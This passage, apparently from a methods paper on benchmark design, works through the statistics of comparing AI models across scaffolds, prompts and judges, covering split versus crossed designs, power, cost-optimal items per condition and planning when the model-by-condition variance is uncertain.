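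This calculation treats V_mc as known. An evaluator who calculates the interval from the spread of the leads across conditions needs a t multiplier, which is larger. With six conditions, the larger multiplier lowers the power from 80% to about 60%, and about two more conditions are needed to bring it back to 80%.

Sometimes the check shows that the plan can't work. The pooled leaderboard data for agents suggest an interaction of about 8 points (V_mc = 64), so detecting a 5-point gap would take 41 scaffolds. With three scaffolds, the smallest gap an evaluator could detect with 80% power is about 18 points, even with unlimited tasks. The evaluator could instead make a narrower claim about performance under one named scaffold. The interaction then puts no floor on the error, and about 1,000 items would be enough to detect a 5-point gap if the other variance components match the running example.

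### Different items for each condition

Suppose the evaluator can afford 400 runs per model. There are several ways to use them.

| Design | E | Detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 items under one condition | 13 | 10.0 |
| The same 100 items under each of four conditions | 10.75 | 9.1 |
| 400 items in four sets of 100, one set per condition | 6.25 | 6.9 |

The second design is crossed and the third is split. To see why splitting does better, count the independent values in each average, as in the derivation of the error formula. Both designs use four conditions, so both have an interaction term of 9/4. Both have 400 marks, so the remainder contributes 1,000/400. But the crossed design contains only 100 model-by-item effects, each repeated four times, while the split design contains 400. With N runs per model, the error variance of a split design is

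E = V_mc / n_c + (V_mi + V_e) / N

Crossing adds V_mi × (n_c − 1)/N to this, which is 4.5 in the example.

A split design still needs every model to answer the same items under the same conditions, so that the main effects cancel. The evaluator should also assign items to conditions at random. If all the geometry questions ran under scaffold 1, a model's strength in geometry would look like an advantage with that scaffold.

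Hardy and colleagues prove a closely related result for benchmarks that each have their own tasks. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over more benchmarks reduces the error from models suiting particular benchmarks, but doesn't change the error from individual tasks.

The next table gives the runs per model needed to detect 5 points with 80% power.

| Conditions | Split: runs (all on different items) | Crossed: runs | Crossed: different items |
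|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17,000 | 49,000 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 5,200 | 16,800 | 2,400 |
| 8 | 3,400 | 12,400 | 1,500 |
| 10 | 2,300 | 10,100 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1,400 | 11,400 | 570 |

Planning for the minimum number of conditions is a bad idea. Six conditions are enough in principle, but they account for 1.5 of the 1.59 allowed for E, and keeping the rest of the error within what remains takes a huge number of items. Using ten conditions instead of six cuts the number of runs in a split design by more than 85%.

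Anand found the same steep rise on MT-Bench. With one judge and the benchmark's own template, reliability has a ceiling of 0.798. Reaching 0.75 would take 77 items, and reaching 0.78 would take 209. With 30 items, two judges would reach 0.75 and three would reach 0.78.

Crossing is still the right choice in several situations, most commonly when items are scarce. If only 100 items exist, splitting them across four conditions, 25 in each, gives E = 18.25, while running all 100 under every condition gives 10.75. Crossing takes four times as many runs, but the evaluator has no new items to use the extra runs on.

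Crossing also suits judged benchmarks where producing an answer costs far more than judging it. Suppose an agent's attempt at a task costs $1 and a judgment costs $0.01. If four judges split 400 attempts so that each attempt is judged once, the evaluation costs $404 per model and E = 6.25. If all four judges score every attempt, it costs $416 and E = 4.4, provided that V_e comes from the judges and not from randomness in the attempts.

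Pilots should also be crossed, with the same items in every cell, because this makes the interaction easier to detect. A split pilot uses more items and can't separate V_mi from V_e, and the evaluator needs both to calculate the error of a crossed design.

### How many runs per condition

So far every run has cost the same and conditions have been free. In practice a new scaffold may take an engineer several days to install. Let K be the cost of setting up a condition, r the cost of running one item on all the models in the comparison, and b the number of items per condition in a split design. The total cost is

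C = n_c × (K + r × b)

and the error variance is (V_mc + (V_mi + V_e)/b) / n_c. Replacing n_c with C/(K + r × b) gives

E = (K + r × b) × (V_mc + (V_mi + V_e)/b) / C

When we multiply out the brackets, two of the four terms depend on b. One is r × b × V_mc, which grows with b, and the other is K × (V_mi + V_e)/b, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal:

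b = √( (V_mi + V_e) × K / (V_mc × r) )

If setting up a condition costs as much as 100 runs, b is √(1,600 × 100/9), or about 133.

| Cost of a condition, in runs | Best number of items per condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 10 | 42 |
| 100 | 133 |
| 1,000 | 422 |

The first row might describe a new prompt wording, and the last row might describe a scaffold that is hard to install. Comparing more models at once raises r but usually not K, so it is then better to use more conditions with fewer items each.

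The rule does not depend on the total budget, so an evaluator with twice the money should test twice as many conditions and keep the same number of items in each. Survey statisticians use the same rule to decide how many people to interview in each town they visit.

For the 5-point target with 80% power, the cheapest plan when K = 100r is 13 conditions with about 136 items each, which costs as much as about 3,070 runs. Ten conditions would cost 8% more, so the exact number of conditions matters little near the best plan. Six conditions would cost nearly six times as much as 13.

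The rule assumes that the evaluator can find as many conditions as the budget allows. If only four suitable scaffolds exist, the evaluator should use all four and then add items until the remaining error is small compared with 9/4.

### What published projections recommend

Anand looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of judge calls per system between items and judges, using crossed designs only.

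| Calls per system | MT-Bench | Screened set |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30 items × 4 judges | 20 × 6 |
| 360 | 60 × 6 | 36 × 10 |
| 1,080 | 108 × 10 | 60 × 18 |

A single run of each combination was best at every budget. According to the formula, a crossed design with a fixed number of runs has the smallest error when V_mi/n_i equals V_mc/n_c, so the ratio of items to conditions should match the ratio of V_mi to V_mc. With nine times the budget, the best design therefore has about three times as many items and three times as many judges. This differs from the square-root rule because adding a judge uses none of the budget for set-up and all judges score the same items.

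The MT-Bench column matches the components for all nine judges. If the other components stay the same, the higher ceiling for the six current judges implies using about 55 items and two judges at 120 calls.

Splitting the questions among judges would probably improve on these designs. Based on the published components, giving each of four judges its own 30 MT-Bench questions would lower the error variance by about a third compared with giving all four the same 30. But the systems would have to answer 120 questions instead of 30, and MT-Bench has only 80.

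An evaluator who varies both prompts and judges can spread a budget over both. Kishore compared such designs on simulated ratings of learners' English, where one call per response gives a reliability of 0.74.

| Design | Calls per response | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 judge, 5 repeats | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 prompts, 1 judge | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 prompt, 3 judges | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 prompts × 2 judges | 4 | 0.88 |

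Applying the idea of splitting to these components gives a better design that Kishore did not include. Three calls, each with a different prompt and a different judge, would have a reliability of 0.89, slightly higher than that of the 2-by-2 design, which needs four calls.

Messing projected the error of 360 possible designs for AILuminate, the safety benchmark. The original design used 141 items, one prompt and one judge. Using fewer items and more judges at the same cost would lower the standard error by 9%. Keeping all 141 items and using three prompts and three judges would lower it by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the original design but lower the error by only about another 5%.

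Nine times as many independent marks would have lowered the standard error by 67%, but the projected reduction is smaller because the 141 items stay the same. These projections are for the level of an average safety score and leave out interactions between judges and the models under test, so an evaluator can't use them to decide how many judges are needed to compare two models.

Messing also tested a plan against known answers, using a pool of 200 MMLU questions. A pilot with 30 questions showed that items were the largest source of error, so the plan was to add the other 170 first and vary the prompt wording only when they ran out. Repeating each call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of this plan. Adding only items reduced the error until the pool ran out. At the largest budgets, the error from adding only items was about twice that of the plan, which went on to add prompt wordings.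 With all of MMLU available, it would make sense to keep adding items for much longer. This result, too, is about the level of a score.

The largest projected saving comes from pooling benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues calculate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, instead of drawing them all from one, would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Running the nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. A balanced selection of tasks would be about as reliable for $19,000. About 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144, which is 83% less than the cost of the full set.

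As a check, they repeatedly drew random tasks from the existing data and ranked the models again. With 15 tasks per benchmark, the new ranking correlated with the full ranking at 0.93 on average, and the same model came first 83% of the time. With 30 tasks, those figures were 0.98 and 99%. The small samples came from the same runs under the same scaffolds, so this check measures only the effect of using fewer tasks.

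The pooled components imply that reliability with one scaffold would level off at about 0.82, however many benchmarks were added. Running the nine existing benchmarks under a second scaffold would raise reliability from 0.75 to roughly 0.84, if each scaffold worked on all nine.

The benchmarks also have to distinguish well between models. Removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark did. Pooling helps only with claims about agent tasks in general, so adding tasks about booking flights does little to show which model is better at fixing software bugs.

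### When more items are the right purchase

Adding items is the best way to reduce error when V_mc is small or when the claim's error has no floor, as in a comparison of two systems or of two models under a named scaffold. For prompt templates on ARC-Challenge, V_mc was at most about 1 when a judge did the scoring. At that value, a single template and 2,700 items would detect a 5-point difference with 80% power if the other components matched the running example.

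Comparing two versions of the same model may require fewer conditions, because part of their interaction with the conditions cancels out. If their interaction effects have a correlation of 0.5, three conditions instead of six could be enough for the 5-point target.

For a general claim, the square-root rule helps decide whether to add items or conditions. If setting up a condition uses as much of the budget as 100 runs, it is better to add items when an evaluation has fewer than 133 per condition, and to add conditions when it has more.

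Even a short benchmark can gain more from a new condition that is easy to add than from new items. Suppose the evaluator has run 100 items under one condition, which gives an E of 25, and can do another 100 runs per model. Suppose also, as in the table, that run-to-run noise makes up 700 of the 1,000 in V_e.

| Use of the second 100 runs | E |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same items under the same condition | 21.5 |
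| New items under the same condition | 17 |
| The same items under a new condition | 15.5 |
| New items under a new condition | 12.5 |

Adding repeats is the least efficient way to reduce error in this table. It makes sense mainly when the evaluator has no more items or conditions to add, or when the claim is only about the items and conditions tested.

The formula assumes that new items are drawn independently from the same population as the old ones. Adding a thousand small variations on the existing questions would therefore lower the error less than the formula predicts.

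### Better items and better scoring

An evaluator can also improve the items instead of adding more. An item that every model solves, or that none solves, does not help determine which model is better. Stanford AIMS Lab measures an item's information about a model's ability by P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for an item the model solves half the time and 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time, so one well-matched item gives about as much information as five easy ones. The calculation assumes all items are equally good at separating strong models from weak ones.

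Anand's screening took only 720 calls and selected items more directly, by how much systems' scores differed on them. The selected items had about ten times the between-system variance of MT-Bench, 0.456 compared with 0.044. The interactions grew too, because items that separate systems well don't all rank them the same way. The system-by-item variance rose from 0.286 to 0.474, and the variance specific to each combination of system, item and judge rose from 0.267 to 0.683.

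With one judge and 30 items, the detectable difference is 1.24 points on the screened set and 0.63 on MT-Bench, but the systems' scores are also much further apart on the screened set. Dividing by the standard deviation between systems accounts for this and gives the following detectable differences.

| Item set | Detectable difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 1.57 |
| Screened set | 1.77 |
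| AlpacaEval 2 | 2.31 |
| MT-Bench | 2.67 |

Screening therefore produced a better test than two of the three public sets, but not a better one than Arena-Hard.

An OpenAI model screened the items, but Anand found that the screened set's advantage over MT-Bench in the share of variance due to systems was larger with Anthropic's judges (3.8 times) than with OpenAI's (3.2 times). This suggests that the selection does not only reflect how the screening model scores answers. Anand also split the systems into random halves and ranked the items by how well they separated the systems in each half. The two rankings correlated at 0.76, so the items' ability to separate systems was not specific to a few systems.

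Two other objections are harder to answer. The screened items no longer represent any ordinary mix of tasks, so a lead on them doesn't establish a lead on the work users bring. Items that separated an older group of systems also may not separate the current ones, as happened when Anand kept only the ten current models. An evaluator should screen with models like those in the planned comparison, then measure the gap on new runs so that lucky results from screening don't count twice.

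A better scoring protocol can reduce error more than adding items or judges. MT-Bench's own template, for example, cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Lowering V_mc similarly reduces the number of conditions needed. If half of the V_mc of 9 in the running example came from a time limit that stopped some models early under some scaffolds, raising the limit would reduce the minimum number of conditions for the 5-point target from six to three. An evaluator should therefore look for the causes of a large interaction before adding conditions to average over it.

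### Planning with an uncertain V_mc

The accuracy of a plan depends on how well V_mc is estimated. In the pilot with six models and five conditions, the 95% range for the standard deviation of the interaction was 1.8 to 4.9 points. Three conditions could be enough to detect a 5-point difference with 80% power if the standard deviation is 1.8, but it would take at least 16 if it is 4.9.

The table compares three split designs that all have 80% power if the standard deviation is 3 points.

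| Design | Power at 1.8 points | At 3 points | At 4.9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 conditions, 17,000 runs | 99% | 80% | 42% |
| 10 conditions, 2,300 runs | 94% | 80% | 52% |
| 20 conditions, 1,400 runs | 87% | 80% | 64% |

The design with the most conditions loses the least precision if the interaction between models and conditions turns out to be larger than expected. An evaluator who doubts the estimate of that interaction should therefore use more conditions than it suggests, and fewer items.

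The number of items per condition is much less sensitive. If K = 100r, the best number is 222 items at 1.8 points and 82 at 4.9. Using 133 in either case would raise the error variance by only about 6% compared with the best design of the same cost. The evaluator can therefore choose the number of items per condition early and decide on the number of conditions later.

Messing's simulations also suggest that it is easier to tell which change to a design would help most than how large that change should be. In the basic version, small pilots identified the most useful change in every simulated study. Violating the assumptions of the statistical model biased the results by at most 9%.

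Hardy and colleagues account for uncertainty in the variance components by recalculating each projection for thousands of plausible sets of them. An evaluator with a simple pilot can approximate this by repeating the calculation at both ends of the range for V_mc. If the plan works only at the lower end, the evaluator can expect to need more conditions.

Running conditions in batches is often best. The evaluator could start with six, re-estimate V_mc from all the data so far, and decide how many more to add. That decision should depend on the estimate of V_mc, not on whether one model's lead has become significant. An evaluator who checks after every batch and stops at the first significant result will declare equally good models different more than 5% of the time.
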